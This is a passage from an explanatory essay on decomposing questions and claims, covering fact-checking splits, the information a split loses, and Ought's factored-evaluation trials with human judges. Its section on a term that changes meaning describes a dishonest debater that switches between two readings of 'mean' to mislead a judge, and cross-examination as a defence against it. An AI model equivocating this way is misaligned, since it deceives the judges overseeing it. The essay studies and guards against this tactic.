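| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5% |

The methods also differ in their prompts, training and underlying models, so the number of subclaims can't account for the whole difference. VeriScore produces almost the same number of subclaims as the trained model but scores two points lower.

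On one set of long chatbot responses, DyDecomp recognised 94% of the supported responses but only 8% of the unsupported ones. When a subclaim combines several facts, a search is less likely to turn up evidence against the one that is false. FActScore, by contrast, splits too finely, producing subclaims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", which need checking but don't help show whether the response is supported. A very fine split can even lose the original claim. The annotation guidelines warn against splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists", which would both be true whatever year he was born.

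The right size for a subquestion depends on what will answer it. The paper trained its model partly on whether a particular fact-checking model reached the right verdict from its subclaims. One test left out the quality score and the initial training on examples, so the model learned only from these verdicts and from correct formatting. It then wrote fewer, larger subclaims. Macro-F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on one dataset but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on another with a different kind of text.

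### Checklists and how well raters agree

Someone judging many splits can't do all of this for every subquestion, so several research groups use checklists. *Distill and Align* has five criteria, which three annotators applied to 429 split sentences from four methods run on 25 chatbot responses. They answered yes or no for each criterion without knowing which method had produced the split. The table shows how often all three agreed, along with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.

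| Criterion | What the annotator asks | All three agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Could a reliable source settle this subclaim? | 81.9% | 0.7 |
| Coherence | Does it keep the meaning of the original sentence? | 73.6% | 0.5 |
| Clarity | Is it understandable by itself, and not trivial? | 81.2% | 0.7 |
| Completeness | Do the subclaims together cover every checkable fact? | 80.8% | 0.5 |
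| Uniqueness | Does each subclaim add something new? | 92.9% | 0.9 |

The annotators agreed most about repetition, probably because it is easy to see, and least about coherence and completeness, the two criteria closest to sufficiency. The paper's own model scored well on all five criteria. However, the annotators were co-authors, and they may have recognised FActScore by its many fragments even though the method's name was hidden.

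Roy Dipta and colleagues use a narrower checklist to judge whether a question is atomic, meaning that it addresses just one thing. The items are whether the text is a question, has a single focus, avoids joining separate claims with words like "and", has a specific answer that can be checked, and mentions a particular detail of the claim. A language model answers yes or no to each item, which they found more robust than a rating from 0 to 10. They report no comparison with human ratings. The model also checks separately whether the supplied document fully answers the question, and must say no if it is unsure.

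A subquestion can pass all of these checks and still get a wrong answer. One claim was that Americans made up three of the top five earners on golf's 2001 PGA Tour, but the table listed four Americans. The system asked how many of the golfers were from the United States. That question is atomic and answerable, but the system missed one American and answered three. It could see the claim, including the number three, when it answered. An answerer given only the table and the question might still have miscounted, but the claim could not have influenced it.

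Earlier checklists had similar items. In 2022, Shridhar and colleagues had four annotators rate the subquestions for 100 maths problems from 1 to 5 on seven qualities: repetition, factuality (whether the problem contains the information needed), logical relevance, sequence, granularity, completeness and fluency. Subquestions from their best model scored higher than those from a simpler one on every quality except fluency, where both scored close to 5. The annotators' assignments overlapped by 40% to measure agreement, but the paper doesn't report the result.

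The 2024 study of visual questions rated subquestions for non-repetition, relevance and groundedness, which means that the image or common knowledge provides the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues adopted these ratings because a model could answer the root question correctly even when its subquestions were useless. When asked why some men's vests were orange, for example, one model repeatedly asked about orange vests. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, scored subquestions for 200 questions on a scale of 0 to 100. Averages for the four open models ranged from 26 to 82. GPT-4V gave its own subquestions 97 for non-repetition, 75 for relevance and 85 for groundedness. Its scores for one open model, before and after extra training, correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9.

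### Good subquestions that don't add up to an answer

A set of subquestions can pass most of these items without answering the root question. To find the number of cells in the frog, a proposer might ask how long an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* is, which country it lives in, and when biologists first described it. Each of these is atomic, clear and easy to check, and none repeats another, but their answers give almost no information about the number of cells.

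An item for relevance should catch such a set, but only if the rater judges relevance accurately. When Roy Dipta and colleagues asked a language model to rate each question's relevance to a claim, it gave nearly all of them about 0.9 out of 1, including tangential questions and ones that led to the wrong verdict. They replaced the rating with a measure of how removing each answer affects the verdict.

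Even accurate relevance ratings don't show whether a subquestion is missing. In one of the maths problems, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts to install updates, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download again. The generated subquestions cover the updates and the full download. Both are relevant and answerable, but the 40 minutes she spent on the first attempt are left out. Adding 20 minutes and 100 minutes gives two hours, but the correct answer is two hours and 40 minutes.

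Omissions like this can make a set of good subquestions worse than none. Shridhar and colleagues found that GPT-2 solved 5.5% of school maths problems without subquestions, 10.5% with a full set of reference subquestions, and only 3.4% with a random half of that set. The remaining subquestions were as clear and relevant as before, so rating each one separately would have given the same scores. GPT-2 was very weak at maths, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

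Only a completeness item addresses omissions directly, and it is easier to apply to a claim than to a question. An annotator checking the subclaims of "California and New York implemented plastic bag bans" can see from the sentence that there must be one for each state. Nothing in the question about the frog's cells similarly points to blood plasma or bone. The automated quality score in *Distill and Align* has no completeness item. It is the geometric mean of separate ratings for each subclaim, so leaving out a subclaim with a below-average rating raises the score, even if the verdict depends on that subclaim.

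## Finding the information that a reasonable-looking split loses

Even when every subquestion looks reasonable, a split can lose information that was obvious to anyone who had the whole question, such as the sentence that follows a quotation.

### Measuring the loss

Let A be the correct answer to the root question, T all the material available to someone who has the whole question, and S the subanswers, which the answerers work out from T. The information that the split loses is

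I(A; T | S)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much someone who already knows S could still learn about A by reading T. It is zero if reading the full material would add nothing. Because S comes from T, the information in T about the answer divides exactly into a part that the subanswers keep and a part that they lose:

I(A; T) = I(A; S) + I(A; T | S)

*AOI* (2025), a paper on agents that work from compressed records, proves the same identity for compression. No combining rule can recover the lost information.

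Suppose a teacher has the marks of three students, Ana, Ben and Cleo, in two tests, and the question is "Did the same student come first in both tests?" A proposer splits it into two subquestions, asking for the top score in each test. Both are clear, easy to answer and about the right tests. But if the answers are 92 and 88, they don't show who got those scores, so Ana may have come first in both tests, or she may have won one and Ben the other.

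The loss is easy to calculate if each student is equally likely to win each test, there are no ties, and the top scores give no hint of who won. The chance that one student won both is then 1/3. Information comes in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The uncertainty here is

−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

The full list of marks would remove all of this uncertainty, whereas the top scores remove none, so the split loses 0.92 bits. Asking who came first in each test would lose nothing. Asking who won the first test and whether Ana won the second would lose part of the information. These answers settle the question unless Ana won neither test, which happens 4/9 of the time. The odds are then even, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the average loss is 4/9 of a bit, or about 0.44.

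As in the test for sufficiency, looking for a counterexample shows whether the loss is above zero. The measure also reflects how likely the counterexamples are, but it doesn't count facts that nobody had. If T includes the share of the frog's body that is cells, asking only for the two volumes loses that share. Otherwise, the person with the whole question is just as uncertain as the person with the subanswers.

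Ought found a real case like the two-tests example in a 2020 trial in which people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time. The claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. One subclaim was that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements, and another was that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading. The judges overlooked that these subclaims left out what the excitement was about. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

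For most real questions, nobody can calculate the loss exactly, because that would require probabilities for every possible version of the material. A critic can estimate it roughly by having someone answer the question from the subanswers alone, and then again after seeing the full material. If the answer often changes, the split probably loses something important.

The reverse test is to delete information and see whether performance falls. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines nearly the same measure for chains of models in which each passes a message to the next. In one test, a model looks for an object in a simulated house and a second model uses its message to finish the task. Removing the object's location and state from the message lowered the success rate from 89.5% to 84.3% for the strongest model, and by 1.5 percentage points for each of two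 weaker ones. In a simulated online shop, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 30.3% to 22.5% when the message kept only the product's name. These drops may understate the loss, because the second model can sometimes find the missing details itself. Yu and colleagues also classified tasks by how much a message would have to contain, but they analysed the tasks to do so and did not measure the loss in bits.

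### Context that cancels a quote

Another claim in Ought's trial was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". These words could refer to teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Other parts of the review make this clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate. Ought describes the pattern with two probabilities:

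P(claim | quote) > 0.6

P(claim | quote, full review) < 0.1

The measure of loss is an average over many such changes of belief. A fall from 60% to 10% contributes

0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.4) ≈ 0.79 bits

The critic in the trial could reply only with quotes from the review, and it was hard to find a 200-character quote that countered the misleading one. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered across a review of about 5,000 characters.

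A critic should be suspicious when a step relies on one reading of an ambiguous word, or when a quote may be ironic or figurative. The critic can show the quote with more and more of the surrounding text and see whether the judgement changes. If the relevant context is scattered, it works better to think of a fact that would cancel what the quote seems to show, then ask someone with the full text whether that fact is true. In the example of the activists, the critic would ask how old they are.

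Ought also suggested letting critics make claims in their own words, but had not tried this when it published the results. A claim such as "One of the activists has graduated from college" is short enough for any judge to read. The judge would still need a reason to believe it, but a single sentence from the review could provide one.

### Meaning spread over a passage

Missing context can make a false claim look true, and a true claim can look unsupported when the meaning is spread over a long passage. One review in the trial describes a character, Ruth, who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole gives a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence does. A reviewer may also spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde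 without using the word.

Suppose a passage has six sentences, each 1.5 times as likely to appear in a favourable review as in an unfavourable one. If the odds start even, one sentence raises the probability that the review is favourable to only 60%. If the sentences are independent evidence, all six raise the odds to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, a probability of 92%. But if six judges each see one sentence and have to say whether it proves that the review is favourable, they will all say no.

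The split would lose less if the judges reported the strength of the evidence as ratios, because the composition step could then multiply the six ratios. This would not work if the effect depended on reading the sentences together. Ruth's encounters are individually minor, and their accumulation explains why she finally snaps.

This kind of loss is most likely when the root question is about tone, quality or style, and even the best quotes support the claim only weakly. The critic can check for it by asking one person to judge the whole passage, then comparing that judgement with the combined judgements of its parts. If the whole passage is much more convincing than the parts, one answerer should receive all of it. Ought expected larger trees to help with such nuances, but the trial's trees had at most two levels. More levels would help only if someone in the tree still saw the whole passage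 or received a good account of its overall effect.

### A ranking over the wrong set

In the bridge question from Liao and colleagues, the system picked the top fifteen states before ranking them instead of after. An invented example with four states, of which the system keeps the two with the most bridges, shows how this loses information:

| State | Bridges | Average age of bridges (years) | Correct rank by age | Rank after filtering |
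|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 900 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| X | 800 | 50 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 200 | 60 | 1 | removed |
| Z | 100 | 55 | 2 | removed |

X is above W in both rankings, so the mistake isn't visible from their order alone. Once the filter has removed Y and Z, no later step that receives only W and X can recover their correct ranks, 3 and 4. A composition step that still has the full table can avoid the error by ranking before filtering. Liao and colleagues' system checked its subquestions and whether the final query matched the original question, but neither check caught the error.

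The warning sign is a filter such as "top 15" or "since 2020" in the same question as a word like "rank", "average" or "share", whose value depends on the set it is calculated over. The critic can write out that set each time, as in "rank by average age among all states", and check that the step receives all of it. The critic can also run the steps in both orders on a small table to see whether the result changes. If the fifteen states in the output have ranks 1 to 15 with no gaps, the system probably ranked them only against each other, because states with many bridges don't necessarily have the oldest ones.

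### Answers that depend on each other

Suppose a key is in one of two drawers, with equal probability, and a proposer claims that it is in neither. One answerer gives a 50% chance that it isn't in the left drawer, and another gives a 50% chance that it isn't in the right one. Both are correct. Multiplying their answers gives a 25% chance that the key is in neither drawer, but the true chance is zero.

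The separate probabilities leave out how the two claims are related. If two claims are each 50% likely, the chance that both are true can be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and multiplying gives the right answer only if they are independent. Even if ten steps are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right can range from 50%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. The earlier figure of 60% assumed that they fail independently.

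Conditioning solves this problem by having the second answerer assume that the first claim is true:

P(neither drawer) = P(not left) × P(not right | not left) = 0.5 × 0 = 0

Barnes and Christiano use this rule in debates. It works whenever the composition step multiplies probabilities. But the tenth answerer has to take nine earlier answers into account, so the answerers can no longer work at the same time or with as little context.

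A critic can look for subquestions that rely on the same source, concern options that exclude each other, or draw on the same limited budget. To test a pair, the critic asks the second question twice, once assuming the earlier claim is true and once assuming it is false. If the answer changes, whoever answers the second question needs to know the answer to the first. Testing pairs can miss dependencies among three subquestions. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, whether the first lands heads, whether the second lands heads, and whether the two match are independent in pairs, but any two of these facts determine the third.

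Yu and colleagues point out that a message may contain everything the next model needs but omit something that a later model needs. In WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, later actions often need an exact email address, time or record number that an earlier step looked up. A message saying that a meeting is on Tuesday may be enough for the model that checks for clashes, but not for a later model that must cancel the meeting by its record number. The critic can find such gaps by starting from the last step, listing the details it needs, and tracing each one back through every message.

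### A term that changes meaning

A term can also mean different things in different parts of a split. The frog example involves two kinds of mean cell volume. Suppose that nine cells in ten have a volume of 1,400 cubic micrometres and the rest have a volume of 7,400. The ordinary mean, which counts every cell equally, is 2,000. But an answerer might pick random points in the tissue and measure whichever cell each point falls in. Large cells take up more space, so 37% of the points fall in them, although they make up only 10% of the cells. The mean of these measurements is

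0.63 × 1,400 + 0.37 × 7,400 = 3,620

If cells fill 35 cubic millimetres of the frog, dividing by 2,000 gives the correct count of 17.5 million. Dividing by 3,620 gives only 9.7 million. Someone who receives the number 3,620 without an explanation can't tell which kind of mean it is.

Each part of the argument for 9.7 million looks right under one reading of "mean". The measurement is correct if the mean is weighted by volume, while the division is correct if every cell counts equally. A dishonest debater can therefore switch to whichever reading supports the part being challenged.

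Barnes and Christiano propose cross-examination as a remedy. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote its answer to the judge. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack.

A good question forces the copy to choose between the readings. The opponent might ask for the mean volume of ten cells, nine of 1,400 and one of 7,400. If the copy answers 2,000, the opponent can object that the figure of 3,620 is a different kind of mean. If it answers 3,620, the opponent can attack the division, because dividing the cells' total volume of 20,000 by 3,620 gives about 5.5 cells instead of ten. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency.

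You can't copy a person, so Barnes and Christiano suggest bringing in a teammate who sees the debate only up to the original statement. This encourages debaters to leave clear notes about what they mean. Honest teammates may still disagree if the notes are vague, so an inconsistency isn't always evidence of dishonesty.

A critic can run a similar check outside a debate by looking for terms that appear in more than one part and that people define or measure differently. The critic can replace each such term with its full definition wherever it occurs, or have each answerer apply it to the same small example, such as a set of ten cells. If the answerers calculate different means for those cells, they are using the term differently.

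### Lost information and other sources of error

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate lost information from mistakes by the answerers and in the composition step. Their systems divide a long text into chunks, have a model process each chunk, and combine the results. They express the system's score, as a fraction of the score for a correct answer, as a product of three factors:

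overall = task × combination × model

- The task factor is the best score that any combiner could get from ideal chunk answers, divided by the score for a correct answer. It is low when the root answer depends on connections between chunks that the chunk answers leave out.
- The combination factor is the score that the actual combiner gets from ideal chunk answers, divided by that best score.
- The model factor is the score from the actual chunk answers, divided by the score from ideal ones.

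Suppose a correct answer scores 1, the best possible combiner would score 0.8, the actual combiner scores 0.6 with ideal chunk answers, and the whole system scores 0.45. Dividing each score by the one before it gives the three factors, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.75. Only the first reflects information that the split lost. Nobody can observe the best possible combiner in practice, so Xu and colleagues rely on indirect evidence, such as how scores change with chunk size.

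In one of their examples, the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose a short list is split into two chunks, one containing 3, 9 and 12 and the other containing 5, 7 and 20. The correct answer is 5. If each answerer returns only the second-smallest number in its chunk, the combiner receives 9 and 7 and can't recover the 5. If each returns its two smallest numbers, the combiner receives 3, 9, 5 and 7 and can find the 5. The chunks are the same in both cases, so the loss comes from the question each answerer gets.

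Xu and colleagues found that prompts written by a planning model worked better than simple prompts that had each answerer solve the original problem on its own chunk. They attribute the improvement to better combination. But in the number example, the simple prompt would lose information that no combiner could restore, so by their definitions the improvement there falls under the task factor.

Some tasks are much harder to split than others. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on texts of about 128,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

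| Task | Whole text | Chunks of 64,000 tokens | Chunks of 16,000 tokens | Chunks of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 15% | 91% | 100% | 99% |
| Find a number by its rank in a list | 9% | 39% | 57% | 47% |
| Identify a character whose name is hidden in a script | 18% | 17% | 7% | 4% |

Looking up a value requires only one part of the text, so splitting loses almost nothing and avoids giving the model a long text, which it handles badly. Identifying the character depends on conversations throughout the script, and accuracy falls as the chunks get smaller. But accuracy was low even with the whole script, and GPT-4o-mini's fell less, from 19% to 12% with the smallest chunks. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference to Llama's accuracy on this task. An overlap can keep a sentence from being cut in two, but it can't connect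 scenes that are far apart.

Tran and Kiela (2026) explain in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that the rule that subanswers can't contain more information than the full material limits what an ideal reader could learn. A model that uses a long text badly may still do better with a few short messages, even if they leave something out, so the results for looking up a value don't necessarily conflict with the rule.

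A receiver can also fail to use a message that contains everything it needs. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, prove that for some tasks a limited receiver makes no errors with the full material but is wrong about half the time with a shorter message that keeps everything relevant.

Their experiments show how much the effect of a message can vary. On ToolSandbox, a set of tasks that require software tools, a small model chose the right next step 88.9% of the time without any message. Its accuracy fell to 65.3% with messages from a larger model, but rose to 91.7% with messages from a model of its own size. The messages may have differed in content as well as form, so these figures alone don't show why the larger model's messages lowered accuracy.

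Xie and colleagues separated the two causes by sending the same message to different receivers. Some receivers identified the right file or tool from the message but still took the wrong action. If another receiver with the same context acts correctly on the message, the message probably contained the needed information, and adding a subquestion would not fix the error.

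## How well people judge a split when each sees one step

Trials that Ought ran in 2019 and 2020 are the most direct evidence of how well people can judge a split. Judges had to decide whether an answer or argument was right while seeing only a small part of it.

In earlier experiments, participants split the questions themselves. Someone might receive the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?", break it into easier tasks for other people, and combine their answers into a list. Ought called this factored generation. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, in which participants split up the work of checking an answer. For the question about nouns, they would choose between two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat".

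Ought had several reasons for the change. Nobody needs to rebuild an expert's good answer from small steps if someone can tell that it is good. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Evaluation also gives a machine-learning system a score to improve, whereas a demonstration only gives it an example of a good attempt.

Another reason was that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. An expert could summarise whole branches so that participants only had to work on the hardest ones, but someone would have to choose which branches to open. Ought proposed leaving that choice to adversaries, who would win if they found a case where the split didn't work. Since these adversaries would already be checking answers, the scheme was close to factored evaluation.

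### A judge who can't read the review

The 2019 trials used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork, and the root question was what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for a whole review, and could ask up to six questions. Two experts who had read the review each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. Neither could lie about what a quote said or where it came from. Both experts answered each of the judge's questions, and a new judge chose between their answers under the same rules. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything.

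Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, explained the method in a 2019 talk using the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. One expert says the plan had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. A judge who knows nothing about the project can't choose between these answers, so they ask for the best argument for one of them. The argument is that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material. Later judges ask what would refute this argument and whether the refutation is true. The last judge only has to decide whether the presenters doubted that the material would work at full scale, and can answer this from one of the two quotes they are given.

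Each judge in Stuhlmüller's example has an easier choice than the previous judge, but the example illustrates the method and doesn't show how often it works. Ought gave no success rate for the 2019 trials and concluded that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable.

One difficulty was finding good questions to ask. Ought had designed the trials as a game in the hope that strategies would emerge as people tried to win. Many of the strategies they found were useful only for album reviews or under the rules of the game. Ought described four that seemed more promising, though none was sufficient by itself:

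- **Claim validation:** split each answer into separate claims, then have the experts give evidence for each one and argue about whose evidence is better.
- **Malicious credences:** ask the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts of it may mislead, and what evidence would help the judge most.
- **Asking for a procedure:** always ask the experts how to decide between the two answers, then follow the procedure.
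- **Factored justification:** have the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, then check both arguments.

Language models don't readily discover good strategies either. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management*, models that could divide a long document among subagents generally did it badly without training, and learning by trial and error was too weak to fix this on a modest training budget. The researchers instead trained a model on examples of a strategy. The agents in *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) receive worked examples of splits in their instructions, and removing the examples lowered performance by 70% on average.

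The trees were also still too large after the switch to evaluation. If every judge asks all six questions, three levels contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 questions. The tree that ran for over two months without an answer at the root had 42 subquestions, and 22 people worked on its 195 assignments. When a tree is unfinished, we can't tell whether the judge would have chosen the honest answer. Ought therefore introduced a version in which the two experts agree on one path to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

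### Judging an argument one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought published a trial in which the judges no longer had to think of questions. It used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a root claim about it, choosing one that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false (a probability of at least 90% either way). The same expert then built the best available argument for the claim, and a second expert chose quotes from the review to rebut each step.

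These arguments, called claim trees, came in three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim, and quotes supported each subclaim. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments.

At depth 2, a judge saw one step of the argument. Some judges estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotes. The question about the root claim is the test for sufficiency, answered with a probability instead of a yes or no. It applied to only 49 of the 207 steps, one in each tree. Ought's accuracy figures combine both kinds of step, so they don't separately measure how well people judge a split.

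At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if the result was above a chosen threshold, and the root claim passed only if every step did, so the weakest step decided the outcome. The results were as follows, where precision is the share of accepted claims that were true and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted:

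| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The figures for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51 trees, although Ought says it restricted the analysis to 49. One of the extra trees has a true claim and the other has a false claim. Without them, depth 1 would have between 31 and 33 correct results out of 49, compared with 34 at depth 2. The second level therefore added at most three correct results, and Ought says the results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. Some judges at depth 2 could also read more text than those at depth 1.

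The figures are also optimistic, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 0.80. At depth 2, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.59. The median with a threshold of 75% gave the same precision, but a recall of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.55. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

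The best setting at depth 2 was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%. In practice, this meant that one judge could sink a whole argument by rating any of its steps well below 23%. Such a rule stops most false claims, but it also gives true claims many chances to fail, since each tree had about 32 judgments. Suppose that each judgment of a sound argument has a 2% chance of being that low by mistake, independently of the others. The argument then survives with probability

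0.98³² ≈ 0.52

so nearly half of all sound arguments would fail. The judges' estimates did vary widely, even for the same step. They also leaned towards belief, with averages above 50% for most steps, including many whose claims the experts had written to be false.

Even so, the arguments helped the judges. When they saw only the root claim, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and they guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 trees. At depth 2, ten trees had a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%, and nine of these trees argued for false claims. The other 16 trees for false claims had no such step.

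### What the judges overlooked

To see why the judges went wrong, Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false positives, which are false claims that passed, and twelve false negatives, which are true claims that failed. (The precision and accuracy it published for this setting imply eight false positives.)

In eight of the nine false positives, judges missed that part of a claim had no evidence behind it. Eight of the nine contained an overly complex step, and seven had both problems. Ambiguous or figurative quotes, as in the example of the activists, contributed to only three.

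The example of the film banned in China shows how judges can miss such a gap. To support the claim that the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had spread, the expert gave four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
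- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Even if all four subclaims are true, they don't show that the excitement was about the political statement, and in fact it was about the film's artistry. The first three are about politics, which probably made it natural to read the fourth as political too. A judge who tried to imagine a reviewer being excited for some other reason would have found the counterexample.

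The expert who chose the rebuttals couldn't expose the gap because each rebuttal had to be a quote from the review. The fault was in how the subclaims related to the root claim, which no sentence in the review discussed. A quote praising the film's artistry would have shown that the reviewer had another reason to be glad, but that wouldn't rule out the first reason. The expert needed to write that none of the subclaims gave the reason for the excitement. Barnes and Christiano's debate rules would let a critic dispute the inference from the subclaims to the root claim.

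Ought suggested rebuttals in the critic's own words, better training for judges, and simpler steps, but it had not tried any of them. Simpler steps would require larger trees, which would bring back the problem of the 2019 trials.

In eight of the twelve false negatives, a mistake by the expert who built the tree contributed substantially to the error. For example, some trees included a subclaim that was too specific. Because the root claim is judged by its weakest step, one such subclaim can cause a true root claim to be rejected even if the others would have been enough to support it. In five cases, it was unclear whether the root claim was true. In six, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree, but five of these also had another listed cause. Better-built trees might therefore have raised recall considerably without any improvement in the judges.

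One remedy researchers have tried is to have model judges list the evidence before giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies claims with conflicting evidence, which models often declare supported or refuted when the correct verdict is that the evidence conflicts. Four models first listed the evidence on each side, then judged the claim in a new context that included the list. This corrected 24 of 44 overconfident verdicts for one model, and 20 of 45, 30 of 72 and 14 of 32 for the others. However, one model that gave 17 fewer overconfident verdicts also reported 11 new conflicts that did not exist, because it had become more likely to report conflicts without getting better at recognising them.

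### Ten minutes on a maths problem

An experiment from late 2018 limited how long people could work, not what they could read. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that require mathematics and code. Each person spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the previous work. Altogether they spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

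The number was low partly because the players' time was divided among so many problems. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one problem, and 48 hours divided among 40 problems is only 72 minutes each. Many might have remained unsolved even if passing them on had taken no time.

But passing them on took time. One player recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. Work went better when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug that probably contributed to its failure was still there at the end.

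Every player in the relay could see the whole problem and all the earlier notes, so it was not a clean test of splitting. A talented player might also solve a problem alone in ten minutes, which would count as a success for the relay. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than when working in the usual way, and they note that they made no rigorous comparison.

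A task can suit a relay very well if someone works out the handovers in advance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system in which each call to a language model carries out one step. A fixed template gives the model just enough information for that step, and a program extracts what the next call needs. Errors are also easier to detect in steps this small. The models didn't have to find a split or decide whether one was right, which was the difficult part for the people in the relay.

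### How much a small trial can prove

People disagree about what these results imply for factored cognition. Sceptics see them as further evidence that intellectual work is hard to divide, which is already familiar from working life. They argue that companies have good reason to divide such work efficiently, but a lawyer and a business owner will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law. Members of a design team have to keep explaining their work to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software. Some work does divide well, as assembly lines show, but supervising AI through factored cognition would require almost every hard problem to divide well.

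Defenders reply that the model copies in a tree, unlike a company's employees, don't compete for promotion. A good procedure also has to be worked out only once, however many copies use it, whereas a company has to train each employee. The tree can also be much larger. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ copies, or roughly 10³⁰. Methods that would be hopeless for 22 people, such as trying an enormous number of splits, might work at that scale.

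The argument from shared goals is weaker than it looks, because much of the difficulty in a company comes from a lack of information. Colleagues who want to help may still not know what the others need or whose mistake caused a failure. The argument from size is hard to test, and one could use it to excuse the failure of almost any small experiment. The argument from procedures is easier to test, by giving people a carefully designed procedure and time to practise it.

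Defenders also argue that small human trials are a weak test, since they would probably fail even if large trees worked. Suppose the chance of failure is 90% if large trees work and 95% if they don't. After a failure, someone who started at even odds should move only to about 1.06 to 1 against large trees (0.95/0.90). A success would move the odds to 2 to 1 in their favour. A trial this likely to fail is worth running mainly for the chance that it succeeds. But anyone who expects every feasible human trial to fail needs some other evidence that large trees would work.

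This defence applies better to the relay than to the 2020 trial, which in some ways favoured factored evaluation. Ought's employees wrote the root claims and the arguments, and were told to choose claims that depth-2 trees could support well. The claims also required only small inferences from the text. Judges still often failed to notice missing evidence.

The disagreement about companies is also mostly about whether people can *find* good splits. In the 2020 trial, an expert supplied the split and the judges only had to assess it, so its results are more relevant to what a critic can do. Ought expected a depth-5 tree to handle more claims reliably than a depth-2 tree. However, each level adds more inferences from subclaims to a claim, and someone has to notice what is missing from each. Greater depth would help only if it made each inference simple enough for judges to spot the gaps.

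In 2019, Stuhlmüller hoped to have relatively conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for limited sets of questions. Instead, Ought turned to Elicit, a research assistant that splits up questions about scientific papers. For example, it might split "Was this study double-blind?" into subquestions such as "Does this paragraph mention a placebo?" In *AMA Ought*, a public question session in August 2022, Ought's staff were at first unsure whether anyone else was still researching factored cognition, then named three researchers who were interested.

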